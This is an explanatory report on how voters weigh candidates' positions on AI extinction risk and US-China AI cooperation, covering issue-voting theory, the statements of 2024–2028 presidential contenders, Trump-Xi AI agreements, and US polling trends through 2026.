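# How voters weigh candidates' positions on AI existential risk and US-China cooperation when choosing national leaders

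## How a candidate's policy position can affect a vote

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Most concerns about this risk involve superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Some politicians think the danger is serious enough for governments to limit the development of such systems, for example by licensing the largest training runs or banning superintelligence. Some also want the United States to seek an agreement with China, the other leading developer, because they think neither country will limit its own development for long if the other does not. Their opponents reply that limits would give China the lead in a technology of great military and economic value, and that Americans are safer if the United States develops it first.

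Voters may agree with one side of a policy debate and still choose a president or prime minister for other reasons. Political scientists use the term "issue voting" for choosing a candidate because of their position on a policy question, and they have argued since at least the 1950s about how often it happens.

A candidate's view of AI existential risk does not settle their view on cooperating with China. One candidate can believe that superintelligence might escape human control and conclude that the United States must build it first, under its own safety rules. Another can dismiss extinction risk but still want a hotline to Beijing in case an AI system sets off a military incident. US-China cooperation on AI means any joint limit, agreement, dialogue or incident channel between the two governments on advanced AI, as opposed to a policy of racing. A hotline would cost AI companies almost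 nothing, while a verified cap on training would reshape the industry, so a voter who hears a candidate promise "talks with China about AI" learns little about whether the candidate wants limits.

### Catastrophic risk and other worries about AI

People who tell pollsters they worry about AI may be thinking of losing a job, a data center planned nearby and its effect on their electricity bills, a child's attachment to a chatbot, or a faked video of a politician. These are good reasons to vote for or against a candidate, but they are not existential risks, and a policy aimed at existential risk, such as a treaty capping the largest training runs, may not address them. Nor does a law that keeps minors off companion chatbots stop companies from building superintelligence.

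Some policies address several worries at once. A moratorium on new data centers would please residents who fear for their water supply, and it would also slow the training of larger models. A resident worried about water and a voter worried about extinction may both back the candidate who proposes it, and the election result won't show their different reasons. The question "Should the government regulate AI more strictly?" has the same problem, since both would answer yes. Votes and polls are evidence of voters' views on existential risk only where the campaign or question concerned extinction, loss of control, superintelligence or limits aimed at them. Views on China need similar care, because someone who is angry with Beijing over trade or Taiwan may still favor a joint limit on AI.

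### The conditions for issue voting

*The American Voter* (1960), the classic account by Angus Campbell, Philip Converse, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes, argues that an issue can affect a person's vote only if the person has an opinion on it, cares about it at least a little, and sees one party or candidate as closer to that opinion than the other. Few Americans met these conditions in the 1950s. According to RePass's summary in *Issue Salience and Party Choice* (1971), the book covered sixteen issues, and on each, only 18 to 36 percent of the public expressed an opinion, had a view of what the government was doing, and saw a difference between the parties.

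Meier and Campbell (1979), in *Issue Voting*, lengthened the list to six conditions:

1. The candidates take different positions.
2. The issue matters to the voter.
3. The voter has a real and reasonably stable opinion on it.
4. The voter knows where the candidates stand.
5. The voter backs the candidate whose position is nearer.
6. The opinion came before the choice of candidate.

They tested the list on the 1972 contest between Richard Nixon and George McGovern. Interviewers spoke to registered voters around Syracuse, New York, up to three times between September and election day, and 626 people completed all three interviews. They used a content analysis of network newscasts and television advertisements to establish where the candidates really stood on eleven issues.

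On the average issue, 21.2 percent of respondents met a loose version of conditions two to four and also saw some difference between the candidates. The loose version required only that people rate the issue as somewhat important, stay on the same side of it from one interview to the next, and place both candidates on the correct side. Only 2.7 percent met a strict version, which required extreme importance, near-constant opinion, certainty about the candidates, and a perception that they stood on opposite sides. The percentages were highest for Vietnam, at 36.8 percent on the loose version and 11.7 percent on the strict one. Americans were dying in that war, and Meier and Campbell considered the election perhaps the most issue-centered of recent times.

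However, four in five respondents met the loose conditions on at least one issue, and about a fifth met the strict ones. These shares are higher than those in any single row of the table because different respondents cared about different issues.

The sixth condition is the most difficult. By November, 86 percent of the Syracuse respondents were voting in line with their views on the issues, but many seem to have picked a candidate first and then adjusted their opinions to match. Respondents' choice of candidate in one interview predicted their later views on the issues better than their views predicted their later choice. Meier and Campbell noted that someone who had chosen a candidate on the issues in the summer and kept collecting reasons would produce the same pattern, so they looked at respondents who were still undecided in September. Of these, 55 percent went on to vote in line with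 the views they had held then, 30 percent voted against those views and 15 percent did not vote.

A poll showing that a candidate's supporters favor limits on AI is weak evidence that the candidate's position won their votes. They may have adopted the position from the candidate (persuasion), or assumed that a politician they like agrees with them (projection). Both happen most easily when people know little about a subject and have not thought much about it.

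### Who cares, and how much

The second condition concerns salience, which is how much weight an issue carries in a voter's choice. A person can sincerely favor a ban on superintelligence but give it no weight when deciding how to vote.

The idea that each issue has its own small audience comes from Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. Only about thirteen in twenty took the same side both times, compared with the ten in twenty expected by chance. Party loyalty was far more stable, while answers on foreign policy were among the least stable. Answers to one abstract question, about the role of government and private business in housing and electric power, almost perfectly fitted a model in which some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. But people who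 had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview had views on it nearly as stable as their party loyalty.

Converse used the term "issue public" for the minority of citizens who care strongly about an issue and follow it. None of the eight issue publics he mapped included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest held less than 20 percent. Limits on AI training and agreements with China are remote from daily life and partly a matter of foreign policy, so a good share of the answers that pollsters collect on them are probably close to random. Even a small issue public can matter, because if one made up 2 percent of voters and all of them switched from one candidate to the other, the margin between the candidates would change by 4 points.

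Identifying the issue public is hard. RePass objected that respondents who agree or disagree with a prepared statement may never have thought about the issue before, and instead used an open question about which problems people considered most important. The answers varied widely and changed over time. In 1960, maintaining American strength against the Communists and relations with Communist countries together made up 28 percent of the problems people named first. In 1964 the share was 7 percent, even though the Cuban missile crisis had happened in between. The coding changed somewhat between the two surveys, but hardly enough to explain the drop. Rivalry with another great power can evidently be a major concern in one election and fade by the next.

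Common sense and psychological theory both suggest that an issue weighs more with people who say they care about it. Krosnick (1988), in *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation*, used national surveys from the 1968, 1980 and 1984 presidential campaigns and found that policy attitudes did more to shape candidate preferences among people who rated those attitudes important. These people also saw larger differences between the candidates, and their attitudes seemed to come to mind more readily. His later study of issue publics, *Government policy and citizen passion*, similarly describes citizens who think often about their issue and choose a president by it.

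Leeper and Robison, in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, are much less sure that voters give more weight to the issues they consider important. Eight of Krosnick's thirteen tests of the idea in 1988 gave statistically significant results, but only two remained significant once he accounted for party and ideology. Leeper and Robison's own 48 tests, on surveys from 1980 to 2008, produced eight significant results in the expected direction, compared with the two or three expected by chance. On average, an issue's effect was about 5 percentage points larger among people who rated it highly important. An experiment in which they randomly assigned positions to invented candidates gave similar results.

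This seems to be the stronger evidence because it is broader and less exposed to persuasion and projection. Part of the explanation may be that it is easy to call an issue important. In Syracuse, 58 percent of respondents rated at least eight of the eleven issues as important to them, and nobody can vote on all eight when each candidate shares their position on only some. Answers to an issue-importance question, which asks people to rate, rank or name the issues that matter to them, are therefore only a rough guide to salience.

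### Positions and competence

In *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), Donald Stokes criticized the habit of picturing politics as a left-right line along which parties move to win support, since many issues don't fit on such a line. On a position issue, such as abortion, voters want different policies. On a valence issue, such as prosperity or honest government, nearly all voters want the same outcome and judge who would deliver it.

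AI can be both a valence issue, where voters share a goal, and a position issue, where they disagree, depending on how candidates talk about it. Hardly anyone wants human extinction, and few Americans want China to dominate AI, so "I will keep AI safe" and "I will keep America ahead" are valence appeals. Supporting a ban on superintelligence or a treaty with Beijing is a position, which an opponent can reject. A candidate who makes only valence appeals gives voters no policy to choose between and encourages them to judge who seems steadier or tougher, and party loyalty will influence most voters' judgments.

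### A simple model

Jacoby (2010) names three influences on the vote that political scientists have generally agreed on since *The American Voter*: attachment to a party, reactions to policy controversies, and judgments of the candidates' personal characteristics. For the policy part there is a standard device, which Merrill and Grofman, in *A Unified Theory of Voting*, take from the economist Anthony Downs. It treats voters and candidates as points in a space with one dimension per issue, and voters tend to prefer the candidate nearest to them. Put together, with competence standing in for personal characteristics, this gives:

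appeal of a candidate = party attachment + perceived competence − sum over all issues of [weight × (voter's position − candidate's position)²]

The weight is how much the issue matters to that voter. Because the distance between the voter's and candidate's positions is squared, small disagreements barely reduce the candidate's appeal, while large ones reduce it a lot. The units are arbitrary, so only the terms' relative sizes matter.

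On a scale from 0 (no limits on AI) to 1 (strict limits), a hypothetical voter stands at 1, the candidate of the voter's own party at 0.2 and the rival at 0.8. Party attachment adds 0.3 to the score of the voter's own candidate. The two candidates seem equally competent and agree on everything else. If each candidate loses *w*, the weight the voter gives to AI, times the squared distance from the voter's position, the voter's own candidate scores 0.3 − 0.64*w* and the rival scores −0.04*w*. The rival scores higher only if 0.6*w* is greater than 0.3, that is, if *w* exceeds 0.5. At lower weights, the voter still votes for the party's candidate despite disagreeing on AI.

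Small changes to the example move the threshold a good deal:

| Change to the example | AI weight at which the vote switches |
|---|---|
| None | above 0.5 |
| The voter thinks the own-party candidate more competent, by 0.2 | above 0.83 |
| The voter gives only even odds that the rival means it, and otherwise expects 0.2 | above 1.0 |
| The candidates also differ on health care, where the voter sides equally strongly with the own party (weight 1) | above 1.5 |
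| The own-party candidate moves from 0.2 to 0.6 | above 2.5 |
| Both candidates stand at the same point | never |
| The two candidates belong to the same party, as in a primary | above 0 |

A party can keep a worried voter by moving only part of the way toward the rival's position. If both candidates take the same position on AI, the issue has no effect on the vote at any weight, even for a single-issue voter, for whom one issue outweighs party and all other policies combined. The issue also can't move a voter at 0.5, who is equally far from both candidates. In a primary, party attachment favors neither candidate, so even a mild preference on AI can decide between candidates the voter otherwise rates equally. AI is therefore more likely to decide votes in primaries than in general elections.

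Voters do not actually calculate squared distances. Some may use a simpler rule and back whichever candidate is on their side of the question, however extreme that candidate's position is. The conclusions about party attachment and identical positions also hold under that rule.

### Choosing a national leader

The model applies to any office, but its terms vary in size by office. In a race for a legislative seat, one advertisement about AI may be among the few things a voter learns about a candidate. By election day, a presidential nominee has been on television for a year or more, and voters have firm views of the nominee's party, record and character. RePass describes a study of the presidential elections from 1952 to 1964 in which Stokes found that attitudes toward the candidates shifted the result far more than even such prominent issues as the Korean War. RePass cautions that those figures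 measure changes in the overall result, not what matters most to an individual voter.

Choosing a national leader also means accepting that candidate's positions on every issue. Voters can elect an AI specialist to the legislature and rely on its hundreds of other members for the economy and health care, but they get only one president, so the sum in the formula covers everything the government does. However, leaders hold summits and negotiate agreements with foreign powers, so a voter who cares about a deal with China has more reason to consider it when choosing a president than when choosing a representative.

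Voters in parliamentary systems choose the national leader indirectly. British and Canadian voters elect a local member, and the leader of the party that can command a majority in the lower house normally becomes prime minister. Someone who votes for a local candidate because of that candidate's position on AI may therefore help elect a prime minister who rejects it. In the United States, switching a vote in a state that one party is sure to win does not affect who becomes president.

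### What different kinds of evidence can show

Candidates' statements show whether their positions differed. If they didn't, there is little point in looking for an effect on votes. Opinion surveys show what people favor when an interviewer raises the subject, including people who had no opinion until then. Issue rankings come closer to measuring how much an issue matters to voters. AI generally ranks low, though a small group of voters may still care strongly about it.

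Experiments are the best way to establish whether a candidate's position affects votes. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between invented candidates whose attributes vary at random, so researchers can separate the effect of a position on AI from the effect of party. But researchers tell respondents each candidate's position, which voters in a real campaign often do not know.

Election returns record how people voted but not why. Exit polls and other large surveys taken during or just after voting can show some of the reasons, provided that the pollsters asked about AI and separated catastrophe from jobs and data centers. Voters who publish their reasoning show how people who give AI very high weight make their choice, but they are far from a random sample. Elections in which nuclear weapons or climate change was at stake offer a longer record of how electorates treat a danger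 that is vast, uncertain and partly in the hands of foreign governments, though the findings may not apply to AI.

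## What candidates for national leadership have said about AI risk and China

Until recently, American presidential candidates said little that helped voters distinguish between them on catastrophic risk from AI. Several talked about AI and nearly all talked about China, but a voter who feared superintelligence would have struggled to tell which nominee shared that fear. Much of what the likely 2028 contenders have said about the danger dates from September 2026 or later.

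### Presidential campaigns from 2020 to 2024

Andrew Yang, a businessman who sought the 2020 Democratic nomination, was the first well-known presidential candidate to build a campaign around AI. He talked mainly about jobs, arguing that automation had already eliminated factory work in the Midwest and would next replace truck drivers and call center workers, so the government should pay every adult $1,000 a month. In a December 2019 debate he also warned that China was overtaking the United States in AI. He wanted to agree on technology standards with allied countries first and then bring China into the talks. Few candidates since have spelled out such a mixture of racing and cooperation. People who backed Yang because of AI were mostly thinking about incomes, so his support is poor evidence of concern about extinction.

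Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 was the first major federal measure aimed partly at catastrophic risk. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any known model had used, and to share their safety test results, but it did not require them to get permission to build one. Two days later Kamala Harris, then vice president, spoke in London ahead of a British summit on AI safety. She acknowledged that AI might help someone make a bioweapon that endangered millions. She also applied the word "existential" to harms already happening, asking whether it was existential for an old man to lose his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. A listener could conclude that Harris took catastrophic risk seriously, or that she thought talk of it distracted from more ordinary injustices.

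Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they called dangerous and a hindrance to innovation, and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. Donald Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office. Disagreement over the order was the clearest difference between the parties on AI in 2024, but it didn't reflect how worried the candidates sounded. Trump told Fox Business in February 2024 that AI was maybe the most dangerous thing out there. In June he told the podcaster Logan Paul that it was alarming, but that the United States had to stay ahead of China in it anyway.

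The two nominees sounded alike on China. Harris told the Democratic convention that America, not China, would win the competition for the century, and she named AI as part of it. Yet officials from the administration she served in had met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describes the meeting as a mismatch because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Harris had little to gain from publicizing such talks. After Biden met Chinese president Xi Jinping in November 2023, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) judged that Biden could not risk looking conciliatory when both parties were so hostile to China. Eleven days after the 2024 election, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put the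 agreement in writing.

Voters would have found few details about the candidates' positions on AI. During the primaries, the Washington Examiner described several candidates' positions as unclear. In August 2024, the Center for AI Policy checked the websites of the presidential nominees and some Senate candidates for its *Campaign AI Scorecard*. A single specific proposal was enough to earn the top mark.

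### Democrats before and after September 2026

Axios reported in *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* that Democrats with presidential ambitions were split into two camps in late 2025. One camp wanted to embrace AI, beat China and win the jobs that come with data centers. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, said, "Together, we will defeat China in the battle for AI supremacy." The other camp wanted to slow down, mainly because of lost jobs and the water and power that data centers consume, rather than the risk of human extinction.

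Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator who ran for president in 2016 and 2020, went further than either camp. In December 2025 he became the first member of Congress to call for a moratorium on building data centers. He also wants to protect workers displaced by AI and to work with China on AI safety, as Axios reported in *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI*. In the summer of 2026 he addressed existential risk more directly, calling on the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control."

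In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic contenders whether they agreed with Bernie Sanders's push to pause AI. Only one answered directly, Axios reported in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*. None endorsed halting the technology, and almost none criticized Sanders. About half did not respond, including Kamala Harris, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and the former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg. Axios had also asked about a data center moratorium and about losing the AI race, and those who responded talked mostly about data centers. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to arguing with Sanders, saying "A pause is fine — but then what?" before he too turned to energy.

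On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote in a post that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives." Within about a day, at least 22 politicians, all but three of them Democrats, responded by calling for legislation, according to a count cited in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026). The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI also asked for more government oversight. *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Beeton and Colvin, 2026) reports that contenders who had avoided the subject in August now addressed it.

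| Contender | August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gavin Newsom | Did not respond to Axios | Signed bills on independent audits of AI models; ordered faster work on "kill switches" |
| Pete Buttigieg | Did not respond to Axios | Said AI "of course" threatens humanity; wanted federal rules like those for nuclear energy or aviation |
| Ro Khanna, representative from California | Backed a pause on data centers in three states | Called for a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models |
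| JB Pritzker, governor of Illinois | Had revoked data centers' tax breaks | Spoke of "the threat AI poses to humanity" and called for immediate action |
| Josh Shapiro | Criticized "irresponsible" data centers | Called for federal rules on outside oversight that put safety first |
| Mark Kelly, senator from Arizona | Opposed data centers where residents don't want them | Promised a bill to make AI companies pay into a fund for affected workers |

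Within about a month, most of these politicians had moved from talking about electricity to talking about AI's risks to humanity. Their proposals were still milder than Sanders's. Audits, certification and a new agency would put conditions on building superintelligence, and how much they slowed it would depend on how strict those conditions were. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, for example, asked for regulation that would let the research continue without destroying anyone.

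Newsom has changed his position the most. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and wrote that the state should not thwart the technology's promise unnecessarily. Two years later he was trying to speed up a law with a similar shutdown provision. NBC News, in *Gavin Newsom takes a populist turn on AI*, links his shift to a widely expected presidential campaign.

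Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York is leading the House push for a data center moratorium, and has focused on water, electricity prices, deepfakes and children's use of chatbots. Her chief of staff declined to tell Axios what Ocasio-Cortez thought of halting AI itself. Voters who want Harris's view of catastrophic risk may have to go back to her London speech.

Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia came closest to proposing US-China cooperation. At a rally in September he said that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs" and "lead the world toward an AI treaty." He did not say that the treaty would need to include China, though it would not do much otherwise. Shapiro, a year after promising to defeat China, said the problem would need international leadership and collaboration.

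### Republicans and the race with China

Trump dismissed the September warnings as a "HOAX" and described himself as the only guardrail that AI needs. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" but granted that some regulation was necessary, as PBS News reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On September 29, after meeting technology executives, he asked for "tremendous self-regulation" (Raw Story, *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI*, 2026) and repeated that the country could not lose its lead over China. The Constitution bars Trump from a third elected term, but the next Republican nominee will have to defend this record or depart from it.

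Vice President JD Vance would mostly be defending it. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) finds him remarkably consistent. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance said he aimed to keep America ahead, resist excessive regulation, keep ideological censorship out of AI and see that American workers benefit. He also said that AI would never replace human beings. In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be slipping out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans might find themselves enslaved to Chinese AI.

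That was an argument against pausing alone. It leaves room for a pause that both countries observe, which treaty supporters say they want, but Vance has not campaigned for one. When the companies' chiefs asked for oversight in September 2026, he said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse." *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (IANS, 2026) reports that he admitted AI carried risks and promised to "regulate smartly" but did not endorse a pause. He worries partly that large companies would use heavy rules to shut out small ones. They might, but they could still be right that their product is dangerous.

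NBC News, in *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis leans into AI skepticism*, describes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as embracing the AI industry, along with Trump and Vance. DeSantis dissents, objecting to the burden data centers place on taxpayers and neighbors and warning that AI could eliminate white-collar jobs. A Republican primary between DeSantis and Vance would give voters a real choice about AI, though mostly about jobs and energy.

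### What Trump and Xi agreed, and what they wrote down

While Trump was dismissing the warnings at home, his government was arranging to discuss AI's risks with Beijing. He and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At their Washington summit in September, they named it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. In its fact sheet, the White House said the dialogue was for exchanging views on "risks and benefits" and added a communication channel for incidents, as Yonhap reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The name is misleading because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, since he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. It does not commit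 either government to discussing systems that surpass humans.

CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that both governments had confirmed the channel. They did not specify how they would use it. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

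Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) that Trump spoke against global regulation that might hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks and keep it under human control. Trump also said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails," according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, but gave no details. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

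The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This promise would be broader than the one Biden obtained on nuclear weapons, which was in writing. Voice of America did not find the new promise in any written statement released after the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

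The commitments published in 2026 are to hold talks and keep a line of communication open, and they don't limit what either the United States or China may build. They still complicate a campaign, because a Republican nominee can promise to beat China and also take credit for the dialogue, while a Democrat who offers only talks with Beijing would be proposing what Trump has already started.

### Leaders in other countries

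Rishi Sunak, Britain's Conservative prime minister from 2022 to 2024, went further on both subjects than any American nominee has. In an October 2023 speech, he used the word "superintelligence" and said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people need not lose sleep over it and that Britain would not rush to regulate. He invited China to the AI safety summit he was hosting at Bletchley Park, against the advice of some in his own party, arguing that a serious strategy had to involve all the leading AI powers. China attended and signed the summit's declaration, as did the United States.

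Little of this appeared in Sunak's manifesto for the July 2024 general election. The Conservatives promised to keep investing more than £1.5 billion in computing clusters to exploit AI's potential and "support research into its safe and responsible use." Labour, under Keir Starmer, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models." Starmer had given no comparable speech about losing control, yet his party made the firmer commitment. British voters worried about superintelligence therefore had to weigh Sunak's warnings against Labour's promise of a law. A year after winning, Labour had not introduced the bill.

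South Korea's June 2025 election was closer to the usual pattern. Lee Jae-myung, who won the presidency, promised 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) of investment in AI and a place among the world's top three AI powers. Voters could judge him on that policy, but it was about economic growth.

### How far apart the American contenders are

In a general election between, say, Buttigieg and Vance, voters would hear one candidate who thinks AI threatens humanity and wants it regulated like nuclear energy, and another who thinks that such regulation may serve the biggest companies and Beijing. They differ more than Harris and Trump did in 2024, and the difference is simple enough for a debate audience to follow. The difference on cooperation with China is harder to see, because the Trump administration talks of a race while also holding a dialogue, and most Democrats have concentrated on domestic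 rules.

The contenders' positions on AI are most alike in the Democratic primary, and a primary is the kind of contest in which AI could most easily decide a vote. Most of these candidates moved in the same direction in the same two weeks. A Democrat who wants strict limits would have to read closely to distinguish Ossoff's treaty or Khanna's criminal penalties from Shapiro's outside oversight, and the candidates may well adopt one another's positions before anyone votes.

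Much of the language on both sides is also too vague to help voters choose. "Guardrails," "regulate smartly" and "safety above all else" are valence appeals that any rival could repeat. In 2024, Labour told British voters in one sentence which companies its law would cover and that the law would bind them. Few American contenders have been as specific, and hardly any have said at what point a company would have to stop.

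The reversals may also lead voters to discount the candidates' promises. Shapiro's two statements on China are a year apart and Newsom's veto is two years old, so a voter may reasonably wonder which position each candidate would hold in office. The kinder explanation is that they were responding to the evidence on AI, which has changed a great deal, but politicians who adopted a position within days of a viral post can drop it as quickly.

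### Why contenders kept quiet, and the case for speaking

Before September, Democrats had sensible reasons to stay silent on AI. It was not a top issue for most voters, parties rarely write new platforms for midterm elections, and politicians tend to ignore problems until they are urgent. *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA*, an August Axios column, acknowledged these reasons but still called the party's lack of direction a failure of leadership. It complained that voters knew roughly what Republicans would do (leave companies alone and beat China) but had no idea what most Democrats wanted. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, guessed that the contenders were waiting for the midterm results before committing themselves.

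Pritzker, Shapiro and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, also had awkward records. They had courted data centers with tax breaks only months before turning against them, as Axios described in *Top '28 Dems retreat on AI* (2026). The projects pleased construction unions, whose support Democratic candidates want to keep. Lower down the ballot, some candidates feared that AI companies would spend against them as they had against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who championed an AI safety bill and lost a congressional primary.

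Carlson thought the caution was "a big strategic error." He feared that Vance might become the first major contender other than Ocasio-Cortez to back a data center moratorium, which would make every Democrat who followed look slow. He was talking about data centers, but his reasoning applies equally to superintelligence, since a contender gains little by being the sixth to raise the issue.

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also argues for speaking out in *2028*. He reports that voters in his own polling preferred, by 25 points, a politician who leads their party on AI policy to one who follows it. He also reports that 53 percent wanted development to continue with stronger safeguards, while 24 percent favored a pause. He advises offering a "third path" between no limits and tight control by a few. OpenAI could accept that outcome, so his numbers deserve some suspicion.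 But it is plausible that voters prefer leaders to followers, and that preference could help a candidate who wants a ban as well as one who wants safeguards.

Neither argument is much help to a candidate who wants an agreement with Beijing. Carnegie's warning about appearing conciliatory still applies to anyone who proposes one, and the Democrats in particular can expect to be accused of letting China win. Ossoff still called for his treaty while running for re-election in a state Trump had carried two years earlier.

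## How public opinion on AI and its dangers has moved

Many Americans were already worried about AI when some politicians began warning about it in September 2026. The public had grown much more uneasy between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, and about half of Americans have been more concerned than excited ever since. The fear that AI will end humanity, however, faded before the 2024 election and has since returned. Liberals now feel it much more than conservatives do.

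### Three series since 2021

Measuring a change in public opinion requires asking the same question more than once. Our World in Data points out that long-running, comparable polling on AI is rare, and new polls with alarming results usually also use new wording.

The longest series appears in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew asks U.S. adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in early August 2023, and it has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The most recent survey, of 3,488 adults, ran June 22–28, 2026. The whole rise came in the eight months or so after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The share was 37 percent in November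 2021, but that figure is not strictly comparable because the question then began by explaining what AI programs do (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share answering "more harm" was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026.

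Neither question mentions catastrophe, but the polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46 percent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. That November, YouGov (2023) put the figure at 43 percent of 1,989 adults. In the weeks after the 2024 presidential election, it was 36 percent of 1,110 adults, as MarketingProfs reported. YouGov (2025) found 37 percent concerned in March 2025 and 43 percent of 1,112 citizens in June. From March 31 to April 2, 2026, YouGov (2026) found 45 percent of 1,099 citizens concerned.

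| Year | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | Gallup: more harm than good | YouGov: concerned that AI will end humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% (Nov., different wording) | | |
| 2022 | 38% (Dec.) | | |
| 2023 | 52% (July–Aug.) | 40% | 46% (Apr.), 43% (Nov.) |
| 2024 | 51% (Aug.) | | 36% (Nov.–Dec.) |
| 2025 | 50% (June) | 31% | 37% (Mar.), 43% (June) |
| 2026 | 52% (June) | 39% | 45% (Mar.–Apr.) |

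The smaller samples have margins of error near 4 points, so the drop to 36 percent and the recovery are probably real, while the difference between 43 and 45 percent could easily be chance. Most of the recovery came in the spring of 2025. The most likely reason for the drop is that chatbots became familiar and the extinction warnings of 2023 left the news, though none of these surveys tested that. Fear of extinction from AI was close to its lowest point in the series when Americans last chose a president.

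The burst of warnings in September 2026 seems to have influenced politicians more than the public. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 53 percent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In March, before any of the warnings, 55 percent had given the same answer to the same question.

### Slowing down and regulating

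*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the most careful recent measurement, a poll of 2,140 adults conducted on September 24–28, 2026 by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In the poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Majorities already thought AI was moving too fast before the September warnings. In a Fox News poll in the spring, six in ten registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly, and in July YouGov found that 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly.

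*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting American workers. The first figure measures support for a goal that almost everyone shares, so it doesn't establish a mandate for action on existential risk. The phrase "under human control" is also broad, and a respondent might picture a superintelligence or an insurance company that lets software reject claims.

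Support for regulation in general is about as broad. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 48 percent wanted AI much more regulated, 27 percent somewhat more, and only 4 percent less. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 percent favored requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. This question is more informative than most because it asked respondents to weigh safety against slower development, though it didn't specify how long the delay would be.

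Far fewer people want development to stop. When Quinnipiac offered respondents four descriptions of what American AI companies should do, 30 percent chose halting powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The typical American is therefore closer to the Democratic contenders who propose audits and certification than to Sanders.

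People are also more likely to be unsure about more specific policies. Only 11 percent of the spring 2026 YouGov sample were unsure whether AI needed more regulation, but 30 percent were unsure whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, which Congress and the White House had argued over for a year. On that question, 31 percent were in favor and 40 percent were against.

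### Differences by party and age

In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives worried about extinction from AI. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Democrats' general concern about AI has also risen relative to Republicans'. From 2021 on, Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited, but the two parties were level by June 2025, at 50 and 51 percent, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026).

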